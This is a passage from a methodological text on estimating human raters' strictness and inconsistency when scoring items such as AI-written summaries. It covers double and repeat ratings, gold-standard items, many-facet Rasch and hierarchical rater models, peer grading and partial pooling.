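Ana and Ben can supply the missing equation by both marking a random sample of the summaries, without seeing each other's scores. If the covariance between their marks is 0.5, then σ_d² is also 0.5, which makes Ana's inconsistency 0.5 and Ben's 1.1. The same σ_d² applies to colleagues who didn't mark the shared sample, because random assignment makes it equal across batches.

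This works only if the two raters' errors are independent. Shared mistakes raise the covariance and make both raters look more reliable than they are. The items sent to a second rater also have to be a random sample. Many teams send only the doubtful cases, and the covariance among those cases may differ greatly from the covariance among the rest.

Estimating how much each rater stretches or compresses the scale requires three raters. If each rater has a multiplier a, the covariance between Ana and Ben is a_A a_B σ_d², and the other two pairs have similar equations. Suppose the covariances are 0.8 for Ana and Ben, 0.8 for Ben and Cara, and 0.5 for Ana and Cara. Real differences between summaries then account for 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28 of Ben's variance of 1.6. So Ben is the better rater, which single ratings could not establish.

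If Ana and Ben have marked some of the same items, and so have Ben and Cara, the analyst can compare Ana's strictness with Cara's even if those two have no items in common. Lange (2019) does this with a table that compares each pair of raters on the students they share. Multiplying the table by itself fills most of the gaps by connecting raters through a third rater. Two groups of raters with no link between them stay on separate scales unless random assignment connects them.

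Long chains are wasteful, though. If every rater has an inconsistency of 0.8, the difference between two raters' marks for the same summary has a variance of 1.6. When ten raters are linked in a line, with ten doubly rated summaries between each rater and the next, the estimated strictness gap between the two ends has a standard error of √(9 × 1.6/10), or 1.2 points. Spreading the same 90 summaries over all 45 pairs of raters, two to a pair, reduces the standard error to 0.4 points for any two raters.

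### How much double rating is enough?

Simulations suggest that estimating strictness takes surprisingly few double ratings. Lange simulated five graders marking the essays of 10,000 students for completeness and style on a three-category scale. Half of the students had two graders, and only their grades were used to estimate strictness. Across 100 repetitions, the error in the estimates fell quickly until about 300 students (3% of the total) had two grades, and slowly after that. In the running example, 300 doubly rated summaries shared evenly among five raters would give a standard error of about 0.15 for the difference in strictness between any two raters.

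In *Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness*, Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) asked the simpler question of whether an analyst can identify unusual raters. They simulated pools containing severe raters and raters who kept to the middle of the scale. The missing data from double scoring had a negligible effect on detecting either kind.

Neither simulation tested how well inconsistency can be recovered, which is harder. With the variances from the running example, the standard error of the covariance is about 1.4/√n for n doubly rated items. For 100 items, that is 0.14, compared with a σ_d² of 0.5.

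Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, worked with much sparser links. Their data came from the Varieties of Democracy project, whose experts score countries on matters such as freedom from political killings. An expert on that question covers about two countries on average, so few experts connect any given pair of countries. Ratings of one country by several experts can show how far they agree about it, but estimating each expert's reliability requires experts who rate several cases and whose cases overlap substantially.

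Marquardt and Pemstein simulated new scores but kept the real pattern of which expert had rated what. Models that allowed for differences between experts did better than simple averages when the experts differed in reliability and in how they read the scale, and about as well when they did not. Separate cut-points for each expert worked better than a single shift per expert when the differences were small, but worse when they were large.

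### Norris's refugee study

The Federal Court of Canada routinely rates some cases twice. When someone appeals the government's refusal of refugee status, one judge reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, a judge, usually a different one, holds a full hearing. *Judicial Errors*, a 2017 working paper by Samuel Norris, uses the second decision to check the first.

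In the model, a judge approves a claimant if

strength of the case > judge's threshold + error

The threshold is the judge's strictness, and the spread of the errors is the judge's inconsistency. Suppose two first-round judges each approve 14% of claimants. The more consistent judge approves more of the strong cases and fewer of the weak ones, so more of the claimants that judge approves should succeed at the hearing before a second judge. Second judges can make mistakes, as long as they are more likely to approve strong cases than weak ones and their errors are unrelated to those of the first judge.

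It also needs both rounds to assign cases without regard to their strength. First-round judges take turns on duty and receive whatever files have built up, and a computer program schedules hearings when judges are available. Where the records gave a claimant's gender and region of origin, neither was related to the judge's leniency.

The comparison works only between judges with similar approval rates, because a lenient judge approves weaker cases, and more of them are rejected later, no matter how consistent the judge is. To compare judges with different approval rates, Norris assumes particular shapes for the distributions of errors and case strength. The model also uses the timing of decisions, because approval rates shift late in the week and at noon hearings. Norris assumes that these shifts come from changes in a judge's threshold, not in the size of the errors. The results were similar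 without the timing data.

For the first-round judge at the 10th percentile, 37% of approved claimants went on to succeed, and at the 90th percentile 56% did. The median judge's errors had a standard deviation of 1.08, slightly more than the 1.0 for case strength. Equally strict judges would disagree on 13.2% of claimants, compared with about 24% if two judges each approved 14% at random. Because approvals are rare, an equally strict colleague would still reject 57.6% of the average judge's approvals.

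No two first-round judges decide the same case, so the 13.2% figure depends on assuming that their errors are unrelated. If judges tend to misread the same claims in the same way, they disagree less, and the figure could be as low as 3.6%.

Norris also asked refugee lawyers to rate the judges. Judges whom lawyers rated as more consistent had smaller estimated errors, but the link was weak. When a judge's rating was one standard deviation higher, the estimated error was only about a tenth of a standard deviation smaller. The link with experience was clearer, as judges' errors shrank by about 60% after their first year on the court.

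### Items with agreed scores

An analyst can check raters against items whose scores experts have already agreed on. A rater's average deviation from those scores estimates strictness, and the variance of the deviations estimates inconsistency. Unlike comparisons among the raters themselves, this check can also reveal an error that all the raters share.

Ten items with known answers give only rough estimates of a rater's strictness and inconsistency. If the rater's inconsistency is 0.8, the standard error is 0.28 for strictness and 0.38 for inconsistency. Yes-or-no labels are less informative, because someone guessing at random has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers labelling 1,000 yes-or-no items, with ten control questions to decide whom to use. Every selection method did better with more control questions. A method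 that penalised uncertain estimates of accuracy chose fewer than ten workers and did better than one that spent the whole budget.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price. The number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of labels the worker provides, so a rater with 100 items would get ten. The paper also warns that workers notice and flag control questions when the pool is small and the same ones recur. A rater who recognises a control question will take more care over it than over the other items.

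The agreed score may be wrong too. If it is the average of scores from three experts with an inconsistency of 0.8 each, its error variance is 0.27, which the analyst will mistake for inconsistency in the raters. Even when the original annotators all agree, new ones may not. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) set aside 12 sentence pairs for quality control because the original annotators had agreed unanimously on the label for each, but the new annotators' labels varied on those pairs as well.

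Some items are designed to have a known right answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two AI responses were and included some pairs of identical responses. Failing to recognize an identical pair is good evidence that a rater was careless, but recognizing one is only weak evidence of how well they rate ordinary pairs.

### The same rater again

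Having the same rater mark an item twice can separate lasting taste from day-to-day noise, which adding a second rater cannot do. If Ana marks a summary again next week without knowing it is a repeat, her taste is the same both times and only the occasion has changed.

Suppose σ_d² is 0.5 and every rater's inconsistency of 0.8 consists of 0.3 for taste and 0.5 for the occasion.

| Two scores for the same item | Covariance | Half the variance of the difference |
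|---|---|---|
| From two raters | Difficulty: 0.5 | Taste and occasion: 0.8 |
| From one rater, twice | Difficulty and taste: 0.8 | Occasion: 0.5 |

An analyst who treated the repeats as ratings from a second rater would estimate σ_d² as 0.8. They would then calculate a reliability of 0.53 for a single rating, but the true value is 0.33.

Few researchers collect repeat ratings. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics report them. Raters' consistency varies a good deal between studies. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, people rated some pairs again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order, and no score moved by more than one point out of five. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and compared them again three days later. They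 preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The unstable preferences were the slight ones, which the researchers dropped from their tests.

Repeat ratings measure a rater's consistency properly only if the rater has forgotten the first score and kept the same standards. Raters who remember their first scores look too consistent. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more than either annotator's new scores did with that annotator's old ones. This could not happen if only the occasion had changed, because two scores from one person share everything that scores from two people share, plus that person's taste. The annotators' standards had probably shifted towards a common reading of the task.

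It is not clear in general whether taste or the occasion matters more. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* found that radiologists agree with themselves more than with each other, which suggests lasting individual differences. Norris concluded that the occasion matters more for judges. If taste mattered much, some pairs of judges should share it, and claimants approved by one should do unusually well before the other, but Norris found no such pairs. When the same judge happened to decide both rounds, however, the two errors had a correlation of 0.32, which could reflect taste or the judge misreading the file in the same way twice. Comparing pairs of judges would also miss tastes that no two judges share, although Norris thinks refugee cases are too simple for many such tastes to exist.

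### A later outcome

Sometimes a later outcome shows which raters were right. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2020) studies Danish doctors deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics for a suspected urinary infection. The laboratory result came days later, regardless of what the doctor had decided.

Suppose two doctors each see 100 such patients, 40 of whom have an infection, and each prescribes to 44. The first treats 32 infected patients and 12 uninfected ones, while the second treats 24 infected and 20 uninfected. They are equally ready to prescribe, but the first is much better at recognising an infection. A third doctor, who treats 37 infected patients and 24 uninfected ones, is about as accurate as the first but has a lower threshold for prescribing. Ribers and Ullrich found wide variation in both skill and willingness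 to prescribe. Their data cover only patients whose doctor sent a sample to the laboratory, so they had to check that this selection did not distort the comparison.

Often the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, whose method Ribers and Ullrich adapted, studied radiologists looking for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researchers could observe missed cases, which come to light later, but not false alarms, because a patient diagnosed with pneumonia is treated and nobody learns whether the diagnosis was right.

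Suppose two radiologists are randomly assigned patients and each diagnoses pneumonia in 10% of them, but one misses it in 1% of patients and the other in 3%. Random assignment means both have the same share of true cases, even if we don't know what that share is. As a share of all patients, the second radiologist must therefore have two percentage points fewer correct diagnoses and two points more false alarms. Since both diagnose pneumonia equally often, the difference is one of skill.

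Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more cases. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer. They argue that less skilled radiologists diagnose more patients because they know a miss is worse than a false alarm, but still miss more cases. A low threshold can therefore result from inconsistency, and an analyst who treats the two as unrelated may misjudge both.

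When raters score items on a scale, a later outcome can serve as a second rating of every item. Its covariance with each rater's scores shows how closely those scores track the outcome. This works only if the outcome measures the quality the raters were judging and its errors are independent of theirs. How often people share a summary, for example, may depend more on the topic than on the writing.

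### A plan for 1,000 items and ten raters

Suppose ten raters have 1,000 summaries to mark and the budget covers 1,110 ratings. Each rater gets 100 summaries at random, with equal numbers from each AI system if there are several. The coordinator then picks nine summaries from each batch and sends one to each of the other raters, without showing the first score. Near the end, each rater gets two summaries they rated early on to rate again, mixed in with new ones.

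| Use | Ratings per rater | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 100 | 1,000 |
| Second ratings of colleagues' summaries | 9 | 90 |
| Repeats of the rater's own summaries | 2 | 20 |
| All ratings | 111 | 1,110 |

The extra 110 ratings use 9.9% of the budget. Every pair of raters has two summaries in common, so any two raters can be compared directly.

With the variances from the running example, the extra ratings barely improve the estimates of strictness. The standard error of the gap between two raters falls only from 0.16 to 0.15, because random assignment already makes the raters' batches comparable. But if someone has been choosing which summaries each rater gets, the overlap still gives an estimate of each gap, with a standard error of 0.4. It also gives a rough test of whether the assignment was random, which should catch a rater whose batch was more than about 0.6 points worse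 than everyone else's.

The larger gain is in σ_d², which was unknown and is now estimated at 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.15. That is still so imprecise that the reliability of a single rating could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.53. The estimate of one rater's inconsistency has a standard error of about 0.23, which is small enough to identify a very careless rater but too large to rank the other nine. Halving the standard error of σ_d² would take about 360 doubly rated summaries instead of 90.

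The 20 repeats estimate the occasion variance for the group at 0.5, with a standard error of 0.16. Two repeats per rater are far too few to judge any one rater. If the main question is whether the raters have different tastes or are just erratic, it would be better for each rater to give second ratings on five items and repeat ratings on six. The standard error of the occasion variance would fall to 0.09, while that of σ_d² would rise to 0.20.

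The plan has no items with agreed scores. By the square-root rule, each rater would need to score about ten such items, which would use up nearly all of the extra ratings. That could be worth it for a newly hired pool with little training, because all ten raters may have misunderstood the scoring guide in the same way.

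## Writing down the rating model

After collecting the ratings, the analyst has to choose equations that could have produced them. It makes sense to start with the fewest terms and add one only when raters do something the equations cannot reproduce, because each new term adds unknowns.

### Strictness only

The smallest useful model is the basic one with the same error variance for every rater:

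y_ir = μ − d_i − s_r + e_ir

d_i ~ N(0, σ_d²), s_r ~ N(0, σ_s²), e_ir ~ N(0, σ_e²)

The notation "~ N(0, σ²)" means that a quantity follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². This model has one unknown per rater, and its only correction is to add the rater's estimated strictness back to each score. The corrected scores then get equal weight, whichever rater gave them. This is a sensible choice for short projects because, with 20 ratings per rater, the standard error of a rater's estimated variance is about 0.4 in the running example, which is too large to show which raters are more consistent.

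### A separate inconsistency for each rater

With more ratings, the analyst can give each rater a separate error variance and assume that these variances come from a common distribution:

e_ir ~ N(0, σ_r²), log σ_r² ~ N(m, v²)

The logarithm keeps the variance positive and turns ratios into differences, so a rater with twice the typical variance is as far from the middle as one with half the typical variance. If m is the logarithm of 0.8 and v is 0.5, about two thirds of raters have an inconsistency between 0.49 and 1.32.

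The common distribution produces partial pooling. Suppose we knew the difficulty of every summary and a rater's scores suggested an inconsistency of 1.6, twice the typical value. The model would estimate 1.45 if the rater had 50 scores, but 1.04 if they had only 5, because five scores can easily look erratic by chance. When difficulty is unknown and each summary has one rating, the scores contain less information about σ_r², so the estimate depends more on m and v.

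The estimates for items change as well, since a low mark now counts for more when it comes from a consistent rater.

Reliability now differs between pairs of raters. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (Mignemi and Manolopoulou, 2024) proves that the usual reliability formula, which uses the average error variance, gives a lower bound on the average correlation between two raters. For example, if half the raters have an inconsistency of 0.2 and half have 1.4, the formula gives 0.33, while the average correlation is 0.38.

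### Ordered categories

A score of 6 out of 7 need not be as far above 5 as 5 is above 4, and no summary can get an 8. A cut-point model handles both facts by assuming that the rater forms a continuous impression z_ir and reports the category it falls into:

z_ir = −d_i − s_r + e_ir

The score is k if c_{k−1} < z_ir ≤ c_k

The cut-points c_1 to c_6 divide a seven-point scale. If the errors are normal,

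P(score ≤ k) = Φ((c_k + d_i + s_r)/σ_r)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The impression has no natural unit, since doubling every quantity in the model would leave the scores unchanged, so the analyst has to fix one of the variances.

*Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* (Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) points out that rounding also distorts estimates of consistency. Suppose two graders round to whole numbers and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true grade is 3.0, they agree 98% of the time. If it is 3.5, they agree only half the time, although they are just as careful. A model that treats the whole numbers as exact would overestimate the graders' consistency in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

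### Each rater's own use of the scale

For scores on a fine scale, the multiplier a_r already describes raters who spread their scores more or less widely. For ordered categories, the analyst can give each rater separate cut-points:

c_rk ~ N(c_k, ω²), with each rater's cut-points in increasing order

A rater who gives only 3s, 4s and 5s has a very low cut-point between 2 and 3 and a very high one between 5 and 6. The model needs no separate term for strictness, because a strict rater's cut-points are all high.

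With random assignment, this turns each score into a position among that rater's own scores. If Ana gives a 3 or less to 10% of her summaries and a 4 to the next 30%, her 4s lie between her 10th and 40th percentiles, on average 0.70 standard deviations below the middle of her impressions. If Ben gives a 3 or less to 30% and a 4 to the next 40%, his 4s average out to the middle of his impressions, so a 4 from Ana suggests a worse summary than a 4 from Ben.

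With fifteen raters and seven categories, this model has 90 cut-points, enough to fit every rater's category proportions exactly. The common distribution N(c_k, ω²) limits this flexibility by pulling unusual cut-points towards those of the group.

### Strictness that drifts

Raters may become harsher as they tire, or more lenient as they get used to weak work. If t counts the batches a rater has finished, a simple model of drift is

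s_{r,t} = s_{r,t−1} + u_{r,t}, u_{r,t} ~ N(0, σ_u²)

A rater's strictness in each batch is their strictness in the previous batch plus a small change. If σ_u is 0.1, their strictness after nine more batches will typically be about 0.3 points from where it began.

Drift is easy to miss in a rater's overall figures. Suppose Ana drifts steadily from 0.4 points too lenient to 0.4 points too strict. Her average strictness is zero, and the drift adds only 0.05 to the variance of her scores. Yet a summary she marks on the last day scores 0.8 points lower than an equally good one she marked on the first day. Comparing the averages of her first and last 50 summaries would reveal the drift, because the standard error of the difference is 0.23.

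That comparison doesn't need second ratings, but each rater must receive the summaries in random order. If the summaries arrive in the order that successive versions of a system produced them, a change in the rater looks the same as a change in the system. In Zhang and Esposito's study of the interview agent, for example, the agent would have seemed to improve if reviewers had slowly become more lenient.

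### The many-facet Rasch model

Language examiners and other testers usually write these ideas in a different form. In the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, a "facet" is anything that affects the score, such as the examinee, the task or the rater. The model describes the odds of each score against the one just below it:

log [P(k)/P(k−1)] = θ_j − β_i − β_r − τ_k

Here θ_j is the ability of examinee j, β_i the difficulty of task i, β_r the severity of rater r and τ_k the height of the step from k−1 to k. For summaries with a single task, it becomes

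log [P(k)/P(k−1)] = −d_i − s_r − τ_k

To get probabilities, set S_1 = 0 for the lowest score and let S_k be the sum of the right-hand side over all steps up to k. Then

P(k) = exp(S_k) / Σ_l exp(S_l)

On a five-point scale with steps at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, an average summary has a 40% chance of getting a 3 from an average rater, and its expected score is 3.00. A rater with a strictness of 1 lowers the expected score to 2.13, a loss of 0.87 points. For an excellent summary with d = −3, the same rater lowers it from 4.79 to 4.48, a loss of 0.31 points, because the expected score from an average rater is already close to the maximum. The basic model would subtract the same amount from both summaries' expected scores.

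Testing organisations favour this model because it has few parameters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply it to AI summaries. The model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and use the scale in the same way. A common extension replaces τ_k with τ_rk, which gives each rater separate steps. For example, a rater who gives too many 3s would have a wider gap between the steps on either side of 3.

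### When "consistency" is a slope

Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, add a consistency parameter α_r to the version with separate steps. For one task, their model is

log [P(k)/P(k−1)] = α_r (−d_i − s_r − τ_rk)

With several tasks, each task also has a multiplier for how well it separates strong examinees from weak ones. The unit of ability is again arbitrary, so the model fixes the distribution of ability and requires the task multipliers to have a product of 1.

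α_r multiplies difficulty, so it is a slope, which measures how sharply a rater's scores respond to quality. The error variance σ_r² in the basic model measures how much scores vary for the same quality. To see the difference, take the five-point scale above and two raters who differ only in slope.

| | Slope of 2 | Slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores for an average summary | 0.50 | 1.37 |
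| Rise in expected score when d falls from 0 to −1 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The rater with the lower slope is noisier, as an inconsistent rater should be, but also gives less credit for real improvements. In the basic model, an inconsistent rater still gives full credit, on average, to a better summary.

The two ideas are closest in a cut-point model. If all raters share the same cut-points and the errors follow a logistic distribution, a slope can be converted into an error variance of π²/(3α_r²). Once raters have their own cut-points, only the ratio of the multiplier to the error's standard deviation matters:

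slope = a_r/σ_r

Suppose Ana has a multiplier of 1 and an error standard deviation of 1, and Cara has 0.5 for both. Cara's error variance is a quarter of Ana's, but their slopes are equal. If each rater's cut-points are scaled to her own spread, the two produce identical patterns of scores. A rater who gives nearly every summary a 4 and chooses the exceptions at random has a small error variance and a slope near zero. Slope better indicates how much we can learn from a rater, but error variance is easier to compare with a difference in points.

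Changing the definition does not solve the problem of single ratings. In the earlier example, Ben's scores fitted both a multiplier of 1 with an inconsistency of 1.1 and a multiplier of 1.6 with an inconsistency of 0.32. The corresponding slopes are 0.95 and 2.83, so Ben's slope could be below or above Ana's, which is 1.41.

Uto and Ueno tested the model on essays by 34 university students, who wrote on four tasks and graded one another's work. Ten other students graded the essays after being told to grade in particular ways. The model correctly identified those told to be strict, to be lenient or to overuse certain scores. Its estimates did not show low consistency for the three who had to grade each essay within 15 seconds. Perhaps a quick impression was enough to rank the essays roughly as the other graders did. If so, a high slope is poor evidence that a rater has read carefully.

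In Uto and Ueno's simulations, ten raters scored 30 examinees on five tasks. When six of the ten had half their ratings replaced at random, ability estimates from the full model correlated at 0.983 with true ability, compared with 0.965 for the model with separate steps but no slopes. With that many ratings per examinee, even a model that made no allowance for careless raters did well.

Sparse data favour models with fewer parameters. In an earlier paper, *Item Response Theory for Peer Assessment*, Uto and Ueno proposed a model with just one severity and one slope per rater because each student can grade only a few pieces of work. They also estimated the spread of the rater parameters from the data instead of choosing it by hand.

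### A true category seen through error

Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, start from the idea that each answer deserves a particular score under the marking guide. The rater sees this true category through error. If the true category is ξ, the chance that rater r gives a score of k is proportional to

exp(−(k − ξ − φ_r)² / (2ψ_r²))

A negative φ_r means the rater is strict, and a large ψ_r means the rater is inconsistent. The probabilities for all values of ξ and k form a confusion matrix like the one in the Dawid–Skene method, but with only two unknowns per rater. At the level above, the true category depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty through a Rasch-type model.

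Patz and colleagues applied the model to mathematics answers from 557 Florida schoolchildren. In one analysis, two of seven raters marked each answer. Rater 13 had φ = −0.07 and ψ = 0.43, while rater 16 had φ = −0.25 and ψ = 0.72. If an answer deserves a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the formula gives rater 13 an 87% chance of awarding it and rater 16 a 52% chance. Strictness was hard to estimate for the two most consistent raters because they nearly always gave the true category, which shows only that φ_r was between −0.5 and 0.5.

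The extra level matters most when answers have several ratings. The ordinary many-facet Rasch model treats ten ratings of one answer as ten separate pieces of evidence about the student. Adding raters therefore moves its standard error for ability towards zero, even though the student has answered no more questions. In the hierarchical model, more raters can establish what rating the answer deserves, but one answer is still limited evidence of the student's ability.

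The same reasoning applies to an AI system's average quality. Suppose raters mark J of its summaries, with R ratings for each, and ignore differences in strictness for simplicity. The two approaches then give these variances for the estimated average:

With the extra level: σ_d²/J + σ_e²/(JR)

Without it: (σ_d² + σ_e²)/(JR)

For 100 summaries and the variances from the running example, the standard errors are as follows.

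| Ratings per summary | With the extra level | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.036 |
| Unlimited | 0.071 | 0 |

With one rating per summary, the two formulas agree, so single ratings avoid the false precision that Patz and colleagues set out to correct. But an analyst cannot estimate σ_d² and σ_e² separately from single ratings, and would need both estimates to predict the gain from a second rating.

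The Florida data show a similar limit. For five students whose results the paper reports, moving from 3 questions to 11 narrowed the average 95% interval for ability from 2.47 to 1.71. Increasing the ratings per answer from two to six then narrowed it only to 1.69. The interval widened for two of the five students, in one case from 1.26 to 1.50, possibly because the additional raters disagreed about that student's answers.

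### Peer grading

In large courses, students often grade each other, which gives researchers data from many untrained raters. Zarkoob and colleagues describe a model that Piech and colleagues published in 2013, in which each grade is

grade = true grade + grader's bias + error

The true grades and biases follow normal distributions, and each grader has a reliability equal to one divided by the error variance. Apart from the signs and the prior, this is the basic model with a separate inconsistency for each rater. The prior here is a gamma distribution on reliability instead of a normal distribution on the logarithm of the variance. Piech and colleagues also proposed a version in which bias changes over time and another in which students with better grades can be more reliable graders.

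Zarkoob and colleagues add grader effort to the model. On each piece of work, grader r makes a real attempt with probability q_r and otherwise enters a grade unrelated to quality. That grade is usually close to the class average, the safest guess for someone who wants to agree with the other graders, but is occasionally random.

An effort term is useful even with one rating per item. Suppose one rater gives every summary a 5. In the basic model, σ_d² cannot exceed the variance of any rater's scores, so this rater's scores would imply that all the summaries are equally good and that the variation in everyone else's scores is noise. A model with an effort term can treat those 5s as uninformative about quality. Single ratings cannot distinguish a lazy rater from one who uses a very narrow part of the scale, but neither rater's scores should determine σ_d².

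Mignemi, Chen and Moustaki (2024), in *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades*, use the fact that every student is both a grader and a person with grades. The grade that student g gives to student i on assignment t is

y_igt = θ_it − δ_t + b_g + e_igt

θ_it ~ N(α_i, η_i²), e_igt ~ N(0, φ_g²)

δ_t is the difficulty of the assignment. Student i has an average performance α_i that varies between assignments with variance η_i². Student g has a bias b_g and an inconsistency φ_g² as a grader. The model gives each student all four characteristics and draws them from one joint distribution, with the two variances on a logarithmic scale. The characteristics can therefore be correlated, and a student's own work can help estimate how well that student grades.

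Mignemi and colleagues took their main data from a biology course in which 274 American undergraduates were set four assignments. They analysed the 212 students who completed at least three. About five classmates graded each piece of work from 1 to 7. Mignemi and colleagues estimate that graders account for 26.1% of the variance in grades, after allowing for the difficulty of the assignments.

The 26.1% probably leaves out random error. The paper's estimates imply typical variances of about 0.05 for students' average performance, 0.28 for changes in performance between assignments, 0.12 for grader bias and 0.63 for grader inconsistency, which is the random error. Bias makes up 11% of the total, but 27% if inconsistency is excluded. On this reading, most of the variation in a single grade was random error, and students differed more in strictness than in average performance.

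Lenient graders were also more consistent, with a correlation of −0.74 between bias and the logarithm of the error variance. This could be a real trait, or it could arise because the average grade was 5.4 out of 7, so generous graders had less room to vary before reaching the top of the scale. A cut-point model would help separate these explanations. There was no clear evidence that better students were more reliable graders.

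A second dataset covered 108 economics students in Spain, each with one assignment marked by ten graders. Graders accounted for 16.3% of the variance. Adding grader bias to a model without grader effects did not improve its predictions, but letting graders differ in consistency improved them greatly. These graders therefore differed mainly in consistency, which a correction for strictness alone would not have captured.

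### Taste, practice and the previous item

The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* combines the slope of Uto and Ueno with ideas from the hierarchical rater model. It is for raters who score each item on several criteria. If θ_i is the quality of item i and c is the criterion,

log [P(k)/P(k−1)] = A (θ_i − ε_ci − β_cr − η_ri − τ_rk − γ_ck)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Slope, which depends on the criterion, the rater and how many items the rater has already scored |
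| ε_ci | How item i departs from its overall quality on criterion c |
| β_cr | Rater r's strictness on criterion c |
| η_ri | Rater r's extra strictness towards item i on all criteria |
| τ_rk, γ_ck | Steps for the rater and for the criterion |

The variance of η_ri, written ω_r², measures how much a rater's strictness changes from item to item. The model has two parameters, a slope and this variance, for what others call consistency. It can separate them because the same rater scores an item on several criteria. With only one criterion, η_ri would be part of the error.

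The dynamic part lets the previous item affect the current score:

η_ri ~ N(ρ_r θ_previous, ω_r²)

If ρ_r is positive, the rater is harsher after a good item, as when an ordinary summary looks poor right after an excellent one. The slope can also rise with practice or fall with fatigue, following a smooth curve that all raters share. Average strictness does not drift in this model, so an analyst who expects drift would have to add a term for it.

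The paper applies the model to 100 people who each smelled ten odours and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. The average slope rose from 0.86 for the first odour to about 1.10 for the eighth and ninth, which suggests people became better at telling odours apart. The evidence for an effect of the previous odour was weak because, although some estimates of ρ_r were large, their 95% intervals included zero.

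For these data, allowing for particular reactions to particular odours improved the model's predictive fit much more than allowing for the order of rating. A version without the terms for these reactions, ε_ci and η_ri, scored 11,159 on WAIC, a measure of predictive fit for which lower is better. Including them lowered the score to 9,660, and adding order effects lowered it only to 9,646.

The model also gives a correlation between two raters' underlying opinions of the same item, which ranged from 0.28 to 0.41 in the pairs the paper reports. Software can calculate the correlation even for raters who have no items in common, but it is then a prediction from the model's assumptions.

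### When raters or items come in groups

All the models so far, apart from the odour analysis, draw strictness and difficulty from normal distributions. Suppose instead that twelve raters have a strictness of −0.3 and three, trained by a different company, have a strictness of 1.2. The average is zero, although no rater has that strictness. Partial pooling with a normal distribution would still pull every rater's estimate towards zero. If five ratings suggested a strictness of 1.2 for one of the three, the estimate would be about 0.7.

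Mignemi and Manolopoulou replace the normal distributions with mixtures that can have any number of groups. Under their prior, a Dirichlet process, the first group takes a random share of the population, the second takes a random share of what is left, and so on. With a concentration parameter of 1, the first three groups take on average a half, a quarter and an eighth of the population. Each group has its own mean and variance, and the data determine how many groups have members. The model pulls each rater's estimates towards those of similar raters, and it can group items in the same way. When there are only a few raters, they suggest keeping a normal distribution for the raters, because so few people provide too little information to estimate the shape of the population's distribution.

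When items are assigned to raters at random, the raters' average ratings can reveal groups of strict and lenient raters, even with only one rating per item. The distribution of item difficulty is harder to recover. With one rating per item, difficulty can be separated from rating error only by assuming something about the shape of the difficulty distribution, and a model that uses a flexible distribution drops that assumption.

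A flexible distribution may also make little difference. In the odour study, replacing the normal distribution of odour quality with a Dirichlet process mixture improved WAIC by only 8 in the simplest model. The best model put one especially appealing odour in its own group and all the others in a second group.

### Choosing a model

The table assumes random assignment. Items with agreed scores and the other sources of extra information can sometimes replace second ratings. For ordered categories, software may report a value for a parameter in the last column even when every item has only one rating. That value comes from the assumed shapes of the distributions or from the prior.

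| Type of score | Suitable model | Parameters that need more than one rating per item |
|---|---|---|
| Fine scale, few ratings per rater | Strictness only | σ_d² and σ_e² |
| Fine scale, many ratings per rater | Separate inconsistency for each rater | σ_d² and the level of each σ_r², though not the differences between raters |
| Fine scale, raters spread scores differently | The same with a multiplier a_r | σ_d², each a_r and each σ_r² |
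| Scores in a known, random order | Any of these with drifting strictness | The same as without drift, which needs no second ratings |
| Yes or no | Rasch model with a single step | Variance of difficulty and any rater slopes |
| Ordered categories that raters use alike | Shared cut-points or many-facet Rasch | Variance of difficulty |
| Ordered categories that raters use differently | Uto and Ueno's generalised model | Variance of difficulty and each rater's slope |
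| Categories with a right answer | Hierarchical rater model | Share of items in each true category and each rater's inconsistency |
| Peer grades | Network model of Mignemi and colleagues | Variance of true grades, level of each grader's inconsistency |
| Several criteria per item | Many-facet model with a term for each rater's taste | Variance of taste, as distinct from item quality |
| Raters or items in distinct groups | Dirichlet process mixture | Shape of the difficulty distribution, as distinct from error |

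## Fitting the model and checking which answers come from the prior

Working through a small case by hand makes it easier to see which parts of a model's estimates come from the ratings and which come from the prior.

### Adjusting one score

Suppose the overall mean score is 5. A rater's scores for 20 randomly assigned summaries have a mean of 4.2 and a variance of 1.6. The variance of strictness between raters, σ_s², is 0.25. We want to know how good a summary is if this rater gave it a 4.

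The rater's average is 0.8 points below the overall mean, but some of that gap could be an unlucky batch. An average of 20 scores has a variance of 1.6/20, or 0.08, around its expected value. Partial pooling compares this noise with the real spread of strictness. If V is the variance of the rater's scores and n is their number,

weight = σ_s² / (σ_s² + V/n) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.08) = 0.76

The estimated strictness is 0.76 × 0.8, or 0.61.

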